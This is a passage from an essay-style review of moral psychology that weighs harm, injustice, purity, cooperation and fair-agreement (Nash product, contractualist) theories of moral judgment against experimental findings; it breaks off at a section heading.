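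Gray and colleagues accept that feelings matter more in judgments of impure acts, but they think this is because the acts are unusual, and that no separate purity mechanism is needed. Their experiment can't test this explanation because all three of their impure acts were also unusual. Their account avoids a purity foundation only by adding a second ingredient, unusualness, to explain much of what pluralists attribute to purity.

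Other attempts to change people's feelings have produced mixed results. In a 2019 study, Tracy and colleagues gave people ginger, which reduces nausea, and found that they condemned some impure acts less. Gray and colleagues object that nobody checked whether the ginger had made people less nauseous. *The Problem of Purity* cites a meta-analysis in which making people feel disgusted had a small effect on condemnation (d = 0.11), which disappeared after a correction for the tendency to publish positive results. Judgments about purity therefore probably don't depend on a surge of disgust. But people could care about purity without such a surge. A believer might calmly object to sacrilege, for example.

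### One procedure or several values?

Some features of moral judgment appear across different kinds of offence. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports three experiments on offences including theft, flag burning, cannibalism, drug use and prostitution. In the first, 151 students compared doing something wrong with letting it happen. For example, Alex pays a masseuse an extra $20 for oral sex. Aaron gives her a $20 tip, and when she begins oral sex, he doesn't stop her. Students judged letting it happen less wrong for all twelve offences, though the difference for marijuana was not quite statistically significant.

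The other experiments compared doing wrong as a means to an end with accepting it as a side effect. In one pair of cases, Tina takes heroin to relieve her backache, while Tracy wants aspirin for hers, but someone has mixed the pills with heroin and she can't tell them apart, so she takes them all. When 183 people online had to choose which act in each pair was worse, for all twelve offences most chose the one where the wrong was a means.

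People's separate ratings of wrongness were less consistent. In both experiments, these ratings did not reliably differ between means and side effects for cannibalism, group sex, or buying and selling sex, which are among the offences that pluralists would most readily classify as impure. The researchers did not match the stories across offences, so differences between the stories may explain this. But the pattern gives pluralists some reason to think that purity is unusual, even in a study that favours a single system.

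DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, who ran these experiments, argue that one mental system probably judges the wrongness of many kinds of acts, since separate systems are unlikely to have evolved the same quirks independently. That is plausible, but it wouldn't make harm the only basic concern. A court can apply the same rules about evidence and intent to fraud, assault and vandalism, although the laws against them protect different things. Similarly, one mental system could apply the same rules about omissions and side effects to violations of several basic values.

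People can also use different procedures to serve a single value. Kupfer and colleagues describe many such differences in judgments about harm alone. People judge how wrong an act was mainly by intent, but give more weight to the outcome when deciding how much to punish it. When they are busy with another task, they judge accidental harms more harshly, even though they can still tell that the harm was accidental. The law also uses different procedures. In England, a drunk driver can be guilty without having meant to do anything wrong, while most serious crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind. The value behind the drink-driving rule is still safety, but lawmakers may drop the question of intent because it is hard to prove or because they want people to take more care.

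Purity could work similarly. If people thought incest was always harmful and excuses for it were rarely true, they might learn to condemn it without asking much about intent or frequency. They would still be concerned with harm, but would have a stricter rule for preventing it. So even a well-replicated difference in how people judge impurity and harm wouldn't establish that purity is a separate value.

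Pluralists would have a stronger case if people regarded two acts as equally harmful and still judged the more impure one worse. The propranolol experiment offers some evidence of this, since grossness predicted condemnation even with perceived harm held constant. But these figures cover only three bizarre acts, and grossness is not quite the same as impurity.

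## Does harm or injustice better predict what people call wrong?

In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) point out that many people accept some acts that cause suffering, such as sending burglars to prison, fighting back when another country attacks, and carrying out painful tests on animals to develop vaccines. These *wrongless harms* show that seeing harm in an act isn't always enough to make people condemn it. A harmless wrong would instead show that people can condemn an act without seeing harm in it.

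Redefining harm doesn't remove the problem. Prison both distresses a burglar and makes his life worse, and the judge imposes it intentionally. It even seems to fit the dyadic template, with the judge as agent and the burglar as victim.

Schein and Gray could reply that condemnation also requires a broken norm, and that sentencing a burglar doesn't break one. They could add that people see the burglar as a villain and therefore hardly see him as a victim. Both replies are reasonable, but the first relies on norms to explain much of which harms people condemn. The norm against hurting people has exceptions for punishment, self-defence and contact sports, and a theory of moral judgment should ideally explain what those exceptions have in common.

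The *deflationary model of harm* holds that people condemn a harmful act when they see injustice in it. On this view, someone acts unjustly when they fail to consider the balance of everyone's interests, usually out of selfishness. A thief puts their own interests above the owner's, and a father who favours one child just because he likes her more neglects the other child's interests. Hitting someone to get their wallet is therefore unjust, while hitting a mugger in self-defence is not.

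The model began as a change to Turiel's view that harm makes an act wrong whatever the authorities say. In 2009, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza asked people about cases such as prisoner interrogation and military training, and examined their reasons. They concluded that people judge a harmful act wrong whatever the authorities say when it also involves injustice or violates someone's rights. The model covers only harmful acts, so someone can accept it and still think people condemn incest for another reason.

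### What does "harmful" mean?

Piazza and colleagues argue that harm predicted condemnation so well in earlier studies because of how the questions were worded. "Harmful" and "cruel" can simply mean that an act causes suffering, but they often also imply that the suffering is undeserved. Few people would call a fair prison sentence cruel, however unpleasant it is. If participants use the words this way, their ratings of harm partly measure how wrong they think the act is. The two ratings will then rise and fall together even if suffering itself makes little difference.

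Their main target is seven studies that Schein and Gray published in 2015. In the first, people named a wrong act and had to choose one label for it: harmful, unfair, disloyal, disobedient or gross. Someone who thought theft was both harmful and unfair could not choose both. Murder, theft and adultery counted as harm, although all three are also standard examples of injustice.

People might also call an act harmful because they have already decided it is immoral. *Representations of moral violations* proposes that people associate moral violations in general with certain features, including being harmful in themselves and being wrong in every culture. Someone who already regards flag burning as a moral violation might therefore call it harmful. In three studies, political orientation and analytic thinking, which predict people's moral values, also predicted how strongly people attributed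 these features to acts. This fits the proposal, but it would also happen if differences in perceived harm had produced the different values.

Harm can look like a strong predictor of moral wrongness when researchers ask about it using the ordinary word "harmful". In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, answers to "How harmful?" strongly predicted judgments of moral wrongness (a coefficient of .51), even with ratings of impurity held constant. They predicted these judgments about equally well for acts people do to themselves and acts they do to others.

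### Separating suffering from injustice

Piazza and colleagues therefore replaced "harmful" with two more specific statements: that the action caused someone pain, and that it negatively affected someone's wellbeing. They measured injustice with four statements, which described the action as unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest. A person's rating of one feature of an action is called an *appraisal*. Participants also rated how impure the action was, how nauseous it made them feel, and how far it involved disrespect for an authority or disloyalty to a group.

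In Study 1, 155 Americans described something wrong that they had recently seen or heard about. Theft was the most common offence (19%), followed by killing (16%) and rudeness (11%). The main analysis covered the 138 offences that the researchers could classify. Appraisals of these offences, including harm and injustice, together accounted for 59% of the variation in how wrong people thought they were. Injustice predicted wrongness more strongly (standardized weight .48) than harm did (.29), and no other appraisal made a reliable contribution.

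A reviewer objected that "unjust" is very close in meaning to "wrong". When Piazza and colleagues left that word out, the weight for injustice fell to .41, while the weight for harm barely changed, at .30. The margins of error now overlapped, so the advantage of injustice in this study is modest. Much the same objection applies to "unfair", which they kept. Piazza and colleagues had criticised "harmful" because it covertly implies a moral judgment, but the words they used to measure injustice imply one more openly.

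They answer that "unjust" isn't merely a synonym for "wrong", and their later studies support this. People rated sex between consenting siblings at about 5 out of 7 for wrongness, but only between 2.8 and 4.2 for injustice. "Unjust" could still overlap with "wrong" more than "caused someone pain" does, which would be enough to give it an advantage as a predictor.

The word "harmful" may make harm look more important than it is, but the harm statements probably make it look less important than dyadic morality claims it is. Schein and Gray count damage to nations and souls as harm, but a nation is not obviously "someone", and a participant might hesitate to call even a dog "someone". The statements also cover only what an act did, while people may condemn an act for what it risked.

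### Ten offences in the United States and Greece

People who recall a recent wrong rarely think of incest or treason, so Study 1 was a poor test of pluralism. Piazza and colleagues next wrote ten short stories, two for each of the five original moral foundations. In one, Abby kicks a dog hard in the head because she doesn't like it. In others, Robin hires only people of her own race, Fiona burns her country's flag in private, Clare curses her parents to their faces, and Lisa eats her dog after it dies. They gave the stories to 206 Americans, then to another 251 with the question changed from "wrong" to "morally wrong", and to 414 students in Greece.

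The table shows how many points wrongness rose for each extra point on an appraisal, on seven-point scales and with the other appraisals held constant. The figure after each arrow comes from the analysis without the word "unjust".

| Sample | Injustice | Impurity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, "wrong" | .47 → .35 | .39 → .43 | .16 → .21 |
| United States, "morally wrong" | .45 → .34 | .32 → .36 | .13 → .19 |
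| Greece, "wrong" | .54 → .46 | .29 → .30 | .10 → .14 |

Injustice predicted wrongness better than harm did in every sample, with or without the disputed word. Without that word, impurity was the strongest predictor in both American samples. Disrespect for authority didn't reliably improve the prediction in the United States, though it contributed more than harm did in Greece (.15). Disloyalty had almost no effect overall in any sample. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Piazza and Sousa conclude that pluralism is right but that these results don't support the five foundations as moral foundations theory describes them.

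Schein and Gray argued that "wrong" is too vague, since misspelling a word is also wrong, and that harm separates moral wrongs from other kinds. The second American study, which asked about moral wrongness, gives their argument limited support. Harm reliably raised condemnation in six of the ten stories, compared with three in the first study. But its overall weight was slightly lower, so asking about moral wrongness did not make harm much more important.

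The results for the flag story fit poorly with dyadic morality. People who saw more pain or lost wellbeing did not condemn Fiona more in any of the three samples, once their other appraisals were held constant. In the second American sample they condemned her slightly less (−.18). That negative figure is hard to trust because people's appraisals of the flag burning were so strongly correlated that the analysis could hardly separate their effects. Still, if people like Ruth condemn a private flag burning because they picture someone suffering, the results should have shown some sign of it.

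Impurity was by far the best predictor for incest, with standardized weights from .42 to .66, while the weights for harm were close to zero. Royzman and colleagues had found almost the reverse. In their work, doubts about what would happen to Julie and Mark's relationship predicted disapproval much better than disgust did. The results may differ because the questions did. Someone can expect sex to damage a relationship eventually without agreeing that it has already hurt anyone. Some people also seem to use "impure" simply to mean "bad", a problem similar to the one with "harmful".

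All of these appraisals are complaints, so they are hard to separate. Piazza and colleagues usually found two groups among the ten ratings, with many items belonging to both, and never found five distinct groups. They also measured appraisals without manipulating them, so a person might have decided that an act was wrong and then rated it unjust to match.

The ten stories also leave out harmful acts that people don't consider wrong. The researchers added petty motives so that nobody would imagine a good reason for the act, such as kicking the dog in self-defence. That made the stories clearer, but it excluded the punishments and justified fights that had first led the researchers to doubt that harm predicts what people call wrong.

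### The boxer and the girlfriend

Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow (2022) tested whether people think it is wrong to knowingly harm someone for one's own benefit. Kürthy and Sousa (2024) describe the studies in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*. In one story, a boxer hits an opponent to win a competition. In another, Jen breaks up with Greg, who will be depressed about it, because dating would hurt her chances of getting an internship. Participants agreed that the boxer and Jen intentionally put their own interests first and foresaw the harm, but denied that they had done anything morally wrong.

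Royzman and Borislow mainly argued against dyadic morality, but they thought the stories also refuted the deflationary model, which they understood as the view that selfish harm is wrong. They argued that for any proposed link between harm and wrongness, there are many cases that fit it but that people don't condemn. They concluded that moral judgments are "far too capricious, complex, conflicting, and context-dependent" to reduce to a template.

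Kürthy and Sousa objected that nobody had asked participants about injustice, so they gave six of the stories to 301 people and added that question. Almost everyone agreed that the main character had put their own interests first, but 55% of those who agreed said this didn't make the character selfish. People seem to use "selfish" in two ways, either for anyone who puts themselves first or only for someone who does so unfairly. Most participants saw nothing unjust or morally wrong in the stories. Judgments of injustice and wrongness were correlated in every story, from .42 for Jen's break-up to .85 for the boxing match.

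In a second study, they tried to change how unjust the stories seemed. Each of 888 people read one version of one of four stories. In the unjust versions, the boxer wins with an illegal punch, Jen leaves a considerate boyfriend without explanation, and an experienced chess player tricks a naive beginner into an easy game. In the fourth story, Mark lets two employees go. In one version, they are his least experienced staff and he needs the savings to become profitable. In the other, they have worked exceptionally hard, the company is thriving, and letting them go will make him only a little more money.

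People were much more likely to call the act morally wrong in the unjust versions of the boxing, chess and dating stories (φ = .84, .81 and .63, where 1 would mean the version completely determined the answer). For Mark, the version had a much smaller effect on judgments of both wrongness (.29) and injustice (.31). Whatever the version, people who saw injustice nearly always saw moral wrongdoing too.

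This is better evidence than the appraisal studies, because the researchers changed the stories and people's judgments changed with them. But the changes may also have affected how much harm people saw. It probably hurts more when a partner leaves without explaining why, and an illegal punch can do more damage than a legal one. Kürthy and Sousa checked that people thought the character could foresee the harm, but did not measure how much harm people saw, so a defender of dyadic morality could argue that harm explains most of these results too.

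*Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) reports a related series of experiments on whether people see harmful acts as objectively wrong, meaning that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. In the last two, the researchers varied how unjust a harmful act seemed. As the deflationary model predicts, people were more likely to treat the act as objectively wrong when it seemed more unjust, whatever the culture of the person who did it.

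### Can an injustice be wrongless too?

Some participants in Kürthy and Sousa's first study called an act unjust but not morally wrong, including 12% of those who read about someone who saved their own life but caused another person's death. Kürthy and Sousa responded by refining the model. An accident can cause an undeserved injury without anyone behaving unjustly, so they now say that people condemn a harmful act when they think the *person* is being unjust in causing the harm. This change is sensible, but it brings the model closer to the claim that people condemn those they blame for undeserved harm, which nearly restates what condemnation is. Kürthy and Sousa acknowledge that their results may partly reflect what the words "morally wrong" mean.

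Royzman and Borislow (2023) replied that wrongless injustice is an empirical fact. They argued that their original studies had already shown it under several conceptions of what makes someone unjust.

The two sides disagree about who decides what counts as injustice, as the sides in the dispute over harmless wrongs do about harm. If researchers define injustice independently, for example as putting oneself first, they soon find cases that fit the definition but that people accept. These exceptions mostly disappear when participants decide for themselves what is unjust, but perhaps because "unjust" already means wrong.

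Kürthy and Sousa partly avoid this dilemma. They define injustice as showing partiality by ignoring what people deserve, and they used this definition and the reasons given by earlier participants to write stories about actions that people would condemn. Three of the four stories worked well, so the definition seems to have some predictive power. The story about Mark suggests that it is hard to predict what people will think an employee deserves.

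### A database of cases

Royzman and Borislow explain wrongless harms differently. In their *database of exemplars* account, people judge a new act by comparing it with exemplars, which are stored examples they have already learned to regard as wrong or acceptable, rather than by matching it to a general template. Similarly, someone might recognize a bird because it looks like the sparrows and pigeons they remember, rather than by checking it against a template that specifies wings and feathers.

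On this account, a boxer's legal punch reminds people of other boxing matches, which they have learned to accept, so they accept the punch too. An illegal punch is more like the cases of cheating and assault they remember. Jen's break-up resembles many ordinary break-ups, which few people learn to regard as immoral. Royzman and Borislow can therefore say that their account is consistent with everything Kürthy and Sousa found.

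It is also the account's main weakness, because almost any judgment resembles some earlier case. The account predicts little until someone specifies which cases a person has stored and what makes two cases similar. Similarity is harder to specify. A punch in a boxing ring resembles a punch in a bar as a movement, but differs from it in consent, rules and purpose. If people consistently compare cases by how much undeserved suffering they involve, the comparison itself relies on something very like a template.

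Experiments on how quickly people make moral judgments give some support to the idea that they rely on memories more specific than a single prototype of wrongdoing. *A cognitive-representational account of intuitive moral judgment* reports that people judge typical immoral events faster than unusual ones, which is what we would expect if they compared each event with a prototype. But bringing one immoral event to mind sped up judgments only of other events that violated the same value. If people used a single prototype for all wrongdoing, judgments of other violations should presumably have sped up too. The result fits a separate prototype for each value. It would also fit memories of particular events, if thinking of one betrayal brings other betrayals to mind.

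The two accounts are not always clearly distinct. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* notes that dyadic theorists have referred to "prototypes or exemplar sets". It also argues that neither prototypes nor exemplars adequately explain how much people's classifications vary with context. If so, a longer list of remembered cases would still not fully explain people's judgments.

### One core, a few or none

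Moral judgment could still have a single core if injustice replaced harm, such as "condemn people who ignore what others deserve". That rule is short, but it doesn't specify whether Georgie and Pitt, Mark's two employees, deserve a new contract after a year of hard work. A theory of fairness as mutually acceptable agreement might supply the answer, and Kürthy and Sousa draw on one, but they reject monism. They think several mechanisms deal with different kinds of injustice, such as unfair shares, undeserved punishments and biased procedures, and they leave open the possibility that some moral concerns have nothing to do with injustice.

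The appraisal studies suggest that moral judgment has a few cores, with injustice and impurity prominent among them and harm contributing less. The weights in such a theory can be stated very briefly, since five of them recorded to two decimal places would take about 35 bits. But they only convert a person's opinions about qualities such as injustice and impurity into an opinion about wrongness. To predict whether Fiona's flag burning will seem wrong to someone, we must first know how unjust and impure it will seem to them, which the weights don't explain.

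A database has no core, and it could be very long. Describing 10,000 stored cases at 50 words each would take half a million words. But if the cases followed a pattern, a short rule could still predict fairly well the judgments of people who relied on them. Suppose that "condemn undeserved suffering" matched the stored verdict in 9,000 cases. A theorist could then state the rule and list only the 1,000 exceptions, even if no such rule existed in anyone's mind.

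Whether a rule like that exists depends partly on how capricious people's judgments are. In Kürthy and Sousa's second study, participants' yes-or-no answers about injustice matched their answers about moral wrongness roughly nine times in ten or more, so their judgments weren't very capricious. But the participants supplied both answers. To work out the injustice answer from the story alone, a theorist would need to know a good deal about what people think boxers, partners and employees owe one another.

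## Could cooperation or fair agreement be the single core instead?

Boxers, partners and employees have obligations to one another that depend a good deal on the terms of what they do together. Two boxers both want a match, so they accept legal punches, but an illegal punch breaks the terms. Some researchers generalise from such cases and look for the core of morality in cooperation, or in the agreements that make it possible. They hope to explain why people accept some harms and condemn some acts that seem to hurt nobody.

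### Seven problems and seven rules

*Morality-as-cooperation* is the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) takes these problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Players have a reason to cooperate when both can gain, but not in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. For example, two animals that fight over food may both be badly injured, so both can do better if the weaker one backs down, or if the one that found the food keeps it.

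Curry and colleagues match seven such problems with seven moral rules. The last column of the table shows how many of 60 societies they found endorsing each rule.

| Problem | Moral rule | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources among relatives | Help your family | 47 |
| Coordinating with others for mutual benefit | Help your group | 44 |
| Trading favours with people who might cheat | Return favours | 43 |
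| Settling conflicts by showing strength | Be brave | 32 |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Respect your superiors | 35 |
| Dividing something that several people want | Divide disputed resources fairly | 9 |
| Deciding who keeps something already in use | Respect other people's property | 54 |

This list overlaps with the moral foundations but doesn't include care or purity. Curry and colleagues think "care" groups together helping a child, an ally and a trading partner, though each kind of help solves a different problem. They see no clear link between purity and cooperation.

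To test the theory, they searched an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of particular societies). They examined 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

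These results count heavily against the idea that any moral rule might be reversed somewhere. But the coding method made it unlikely that any of the behaviors would be recorded as morally bad. The examples of helping family included "being a loving mother", which is hard to imagine any society condemning, and the mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. The researchers also couldn't tell from the ethnographies how strongly each society held a rule or what it did when two rules conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others the reverse.

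The figure for fairness is low partly because a paragraph counted only if dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, at first counted another 148 paragraphs because they praised sharing in general. Curry and colleagues excluded these, partly because they often couldn't tell whether the sharing was with relatives, friends or strangers. That is reasonable given their theory, but a defender of the care foundation would say that people who praise generosity without specifying a recipient may simply value generosity.

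In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that showing that people moralize cooperation isn't enough, because the theory also requires that they don't moralize anything else. He offered the treatment of the dead and much of sexual morality as possible counterexamples, and thought it hardly plausible that people outraged by a man having sex with a pig are upset because he's a bad cooperator. Only 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs, or 22%, contained a verdict on any of the seven behaviours. Many of the rest may contain no moral verdict, but Curry and colleagues did come across other moral concerns, including honesty, hard work, chastity and the behaviour that gods and ancestors expect.

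They replied that bestiality may be shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate, and that Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family. Explanations like these are too easy to produce, because a theorist can connect almost any rule to one of the seven kinds of cooperation, just as a theorist who looks hard enough can usually find a victim.

Morality-as-cooperation is better at explaining moral judgments about harm. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as battery, approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment, and be neutral about harm in open competition. The theory therefore doesn't need a list of exceptions to a rule against hurting people to explain why people accept prison sentences and legal punches in boxing.

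### The largest Nash product

A rule such as "divide disputed resources fairly" doesn't specify what a fair division is. The evolutionary theorists André, Fitouchi, Debove and Baumard have proposed a formula for it. *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer* (André, 2022) summarises their argument, which starts from the premise that natural selection favours people who look like good partners to invest in. Someone who takes as much as possible from every interaction gains now but puts off future partners, and someone who takes too little loses now. In a simple model with two players, this trade-off leads people to choose whatever maximises the *generalized Nash product*.

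The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 analysed how two rational people would divide something if both had to agree. Each person has a fallback, which is what they would get without a deal. The ordinary Nash product of a deal is one person's gain over their fallback multiplied by the other's. In the generalized version, each gain can have its own exponent, so that one person's gain counts for more.

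Suppose Ana and Ben have ten units to share, and without a deal Ana gets 2 and Ben gets nothing. If they split the ten equally, Ana gains 3 and Ben gains 5, and the product of their gains is 15. If Ana gets 6 and Ben gets 4, both gain 4, and the product is 16. The best split is 6 to 4 because their gains always add up to 8, and two numbers that add up to 8 have the largest product when both are 4. If Ana also got nothing without a deal, the best split would be 5 to 5.

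Multiplying people's gains can give a very different answer from adding them. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues imagine ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. The largest total, $20, requires giving every token to the second person. The first person would gain nothing, so they would never agree, and the product would be zero. The product is largest when each person gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. The total is then only $15, but most people would probably think this split fairer.

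Some evidence suggests that people think this way. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs who worked together divided resources roughly as Nash's formula predicts and considered the result fair. But Malter and Metcalfe report in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* that more than 80% of participants judged the Nash outcome of one scenario immoral. In a second scenario, the most common answer was "immoral".

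Fallbacks may explain much of the trouble. Suppose an employer could get nine of the ten units without a particular worker, who has no other way to earn anything. A deal then creates only one extra unit, so the formula gives the employer 9.5 and the worker 0.5. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people see something wrong with such a deal, even if the worker accepts it and is better off. They suggest that people may instead be thinking about a rule for all of society, which they might have to live under as employer or worker. That would favour more equal shares. But the theory then gives two answers, so a theorist has to know which bargain people have in mind before predicting their judgment.

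People's own positions also affect which deal they consider fair. In another comment on morality-as-cooperation, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Curry and colleagues replied that they would expect this, since people choosing between cooperative arrangements should prefer the one that benefits them most. That may be true, but then two people who both want a fair agreement can still disagree about what it is.

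### Cheaper than negotiating

Levine and colleagues try to explain how people make everyday moral decisions, such as whether to take a colleague's snack, usually without calculating anything. They start from *contractualism*, a family of philosophical views on which the right acts are roughly those that the people affected would agree to. Ideally, everyone would negotiate, but that takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts that usually come close to what they would have agreed. Levine and colleagues call this *resource-rational*, meaning that people make good use of limited time and thought.

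One shortcut is to imagine the negotiation. A hungry person who knows that a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk can consider whether she would agree to share one if she were there. Relying on precedent, such as her not minding last time, takes even less effort.

People can also save effort by settling on a general standard and reusing it. They may agree, usually without saying so, on how much weight each person's welfare should get, then judge each new case by adding up the weighted harms and benefits. Or they may agree on a rule, such as waiting in line for coffee, so they don't have to work out the consequences at all.

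Psychologists have often treated following rules and counting outcomes as rival systems, which conflict in the dilemma of whether to kill one person to save five. Levine and colleagues think both are often ways to approximate agreement with less effort. Others had already argued that moral rules are shortcuts to the greatest total welfare. The two views differ about promises. If breaking a promise would benefit one person slightly more than it hurt the other, a shortcut to total welfare should allow it. Most people think the promise still binds unless the person it was made to releases the one who made it, as one would expect of an agreement.

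The theory can also explain exceptions to rules. Most customers will let someone who received the wrong coffee go to the front of the queue, but not someone who is merely in a hurry. Both would benefit equally, but the customer with the wrong coffee has already waited their turn. Letting them skip the queue still divides the waiting fairly, which is the purpose of the rule.

Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants considered someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was impossible to reach. Participants tended to find this acceptable if the neighbour's share of the money was large enough that the neighbour would probably have agreed. A model of imagined bargaining predicted their judgments better than models based on rules or total welfare. This is good evidence that people sometimes imagine a negotiation, but the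 case seems designed to make them do so, since no familiar rule applies and the obvious question is what the neighbour would want.

Levine and colleagues don't claim to have found the single core of morality. They say their theory doesn't explain the condemnation of victimless acts such as consensual incest, and that parents' sense of duty to their children probably comes from natural selection rather than any kind of bargaining. The duty to look after an infant seems to be one of the strongest moral duties, even though infants have almost no bargaining power.

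### Why condemn a private pleasure?

André and his colleagues are more ambitious and try to explain victimless wrongs too. *Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) focuses on *puritanical morality*, which condemns pleasures such as drinking, gluttony, masturbation, gambling and some kinds of dancing, and praises modesty, self-discipline and piety. Puritanical morality looks like a serious problem for any theory based on cooperation, because someone who overeats alone cheats nobody. It is also puzzling that these concerns so often appear together, in religious traditions as different as Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism.

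Fitouchi and colleagues argue that self-control explains both puzzles. Cheating often brings immediate benefits, while the benefits of a reputation for honesty build up over many years, so cooperation requires people to resist temptation. People see in everyday life that it takes self-control to stay faithful to a spouse, do a fair share of the work or walk away from a fight. They also believe that indulging in pleasures weakens self-control, and that fasting, prayer and daily discipline strengthen it. They therefore condemn gluttons and drunks as people who are becoming less trustworthy. The theory only requires that people believe indulgence has this effect, whether or not it does.

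This explains some things that disgust doesn't. Gluttony usually involves delicious rather than rotten food, and medieval Christian moralists worried about lust because intense sexual pleasure could overwhelm reason. It also explains why some societies condemned even frequent sex between spouses, although it doesn't threaten anyone else's marriage.

Fitouchi and Nettle (2025) tested the theory in five experiments with more than 3,000 people, reported in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*. In three of them, participants read about people who began to indulge more or less in sex, food, alcohol or inactivity, without harming anyone else. Participants expected those who indulged more to become more likely to cheat, apparently because they expected the indulgence to reduce self-control.

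Participants might have thought pleasure-seekers were untrustworthy to begin with. Another experiment addressed this by describing a scientific study in which one group had to consume more bodily pleasures and a psychologically similar group did not. Participants still expected more cheating from the group that indulged. This is fairly strong evidence that people think indulgence itself makes someone more likely to cheat.

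It's less clear that the belief explains the condemnation. In all five experiments, people who thought indulgence reduced self-control and cooperation also tended to condemn it more, but as with perceived harm, the condemnation might have come first. In a further experiment about a village that relaxed its regulations on sex, food and alcohol, participants thought the change would reduce self-control and cooperation, but they judged enforcing puritanical prohibitions even more negatively. So people can share the belief without wanting the rules it supposedly leads to.

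Kurt Gray and other defenders of dyadic morality accept that self-control helps explain some puritanical rules, but they think perceived harm explains more. People condemn rolling in urine, though it doesn't make anyone less likely to repay a loan. The same is true of eating chicken after a father's funeral, which Shweder's Brahmans condemn for the sake of the father's soul. Gray's side also thinks the self-control explanation is partly about harm, because puritans expect a society of people who can't control themselves to hurt its most vulnerable members.

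The objection about urine is correct, but Fitouchi and colleagues never claimed to explain all of purity. They set aside concerns about contamination, and they think psychologists' stories about corpses and dead chickens have little to do with what puritans worry about. This narrower scope makes their theory more plausible but leaves out many of the cases that pluralists use to argue for a separate purity foundation. Kollareth and Russell (2023), in *Purity is not a distinct moral domain*, are more optimistic about the cooperation account, which they call an important advance. They deny that disgust, a tainted soul or a reduced role for intent sets purity apart from the rest of morality.

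The dispute with Gray is hard to settle because Fitouchi and colleagues themselves say that puritanical morality reduces to concerns about "harm or fairness". Both sides expect people to condemn drinking that leads to violence. They should differ when drinking leads to cheating without suffering, or to suffering without cheating. For example, drink might make Omar skip his turn at repairing the village well, though his neighbours enjoy the work and never miss him. Or it might make him clumsy, so that he does his share but accidentally injures someone. If people condemned the drinking more in the first case, that would favour cooperation, and if they condemned it more in the second, that would favour harm.

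### Function, mechanism and what people care about

These theories don't all claim the same kind of unity. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, distinguish the question of how people come to make moral judgments, which concerns mental and social mechanisms, from the question of why humans have morality at all, which concerns its evolutionary advantages. What people care about is a third question. For example, sweating and shivering are different mechanisms with the same function, keeping body temperature steady, but a shivering person wants a coat and may never have thought about body temperature.

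Curry and colleagues claim only that morality has a single function. They are pluralists about its psychology, since they expect it to involve many mechanisms, with separate innate adaptations for areas such as family, property and bravery, each with its own genetic influences and brain structures. Bloom points out that Haidt also thinks morality's purpose is to restrain self-interest and make cooperative societies possible. Haidt and Curry therefore agree about morality's function and disagree mainly about which moral concerns to list.

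Fitouchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the mind has one moral system, which detects threats to mutually beneficial cooperation. If they are right, this system is the kind of single mechanism monists are looking for. Levine and colleagues take a middle position. They think people use several mechanisms that all approximate the same ideal. For example, someone who keeps a promise out of habit is following a rule and may not be thinking about agreement, even if agreement explains why the rule exists.

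Even the claim that morality has a single function, cooperation, is open to question. Avataneo, Norman and Persico model the five original moral foundations as changes to the payoffs in a simple two-player game. They find that all five can survive natural selection, but that some leave the players no better off than they would be without them. This mathematical result doesn't show how human morality evolved, but it does show that a moral concern could persist without solving a problem of cooperation.

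In *Questioning origins*, Hufendiek (2025) argues that claims about the origin of morality combine history with a value judgment about which abilities or norms make us moral. Two theorists could therefore agree about everything that happened in human evolution and still name different origins. One who thinks morality is mainly about caring will trace it to the bond between mothers and infants, while one who thinks it is mainly about treating others as equals will trace it to cooperation between partners.

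People may care about something quite different from the evolutionary function that explains why they care. A man might visit an old friend with advanced dementia who can't return the kindness or tell anyone about it. His loyalty may have evolved because loyal people made reliable partners in mutual help, but he cares about his friend. Learning that the visits did nothing for cooperation would give him no obvious reason to stop. A single evolutionary function is therefore weak evidence that human values have a compact core, since the function, like genetic fitness, may lie entirely outside the mind.

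Fair agreement is a better candidate, since people sometimes do think about what others would accept. But it couldn't generate all human values, because bargaining starts from what people already want. Working out the Nash product for Ana and Ben requires knowing how much each of them values every possible outcome, including no deal. Ana might want her share so she can hear music, and Ben might want his so he can cross an ocean. In his comment on morality-as-cooperation, the philosopher David Wong similarly points out that a worthwhile life can include beauty and the freedom to pursue one's own ideals. Curry and colleagues agree, and reply that only some human values are cooperative and therefore moral.

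## How much must be added to a simple core before it yields human judgments?

A theory of perceived harm, like a theory of fair agreement, can't predict a judgment without added information, in this case about whom people see as victims. Political disagreement is a good way to find out how much must be added. If liberals and conservatives share one moral core, whatever makes them disagree about flag burning or immigration lies outside that core, and a full theory must include it.

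### Two foundations or five

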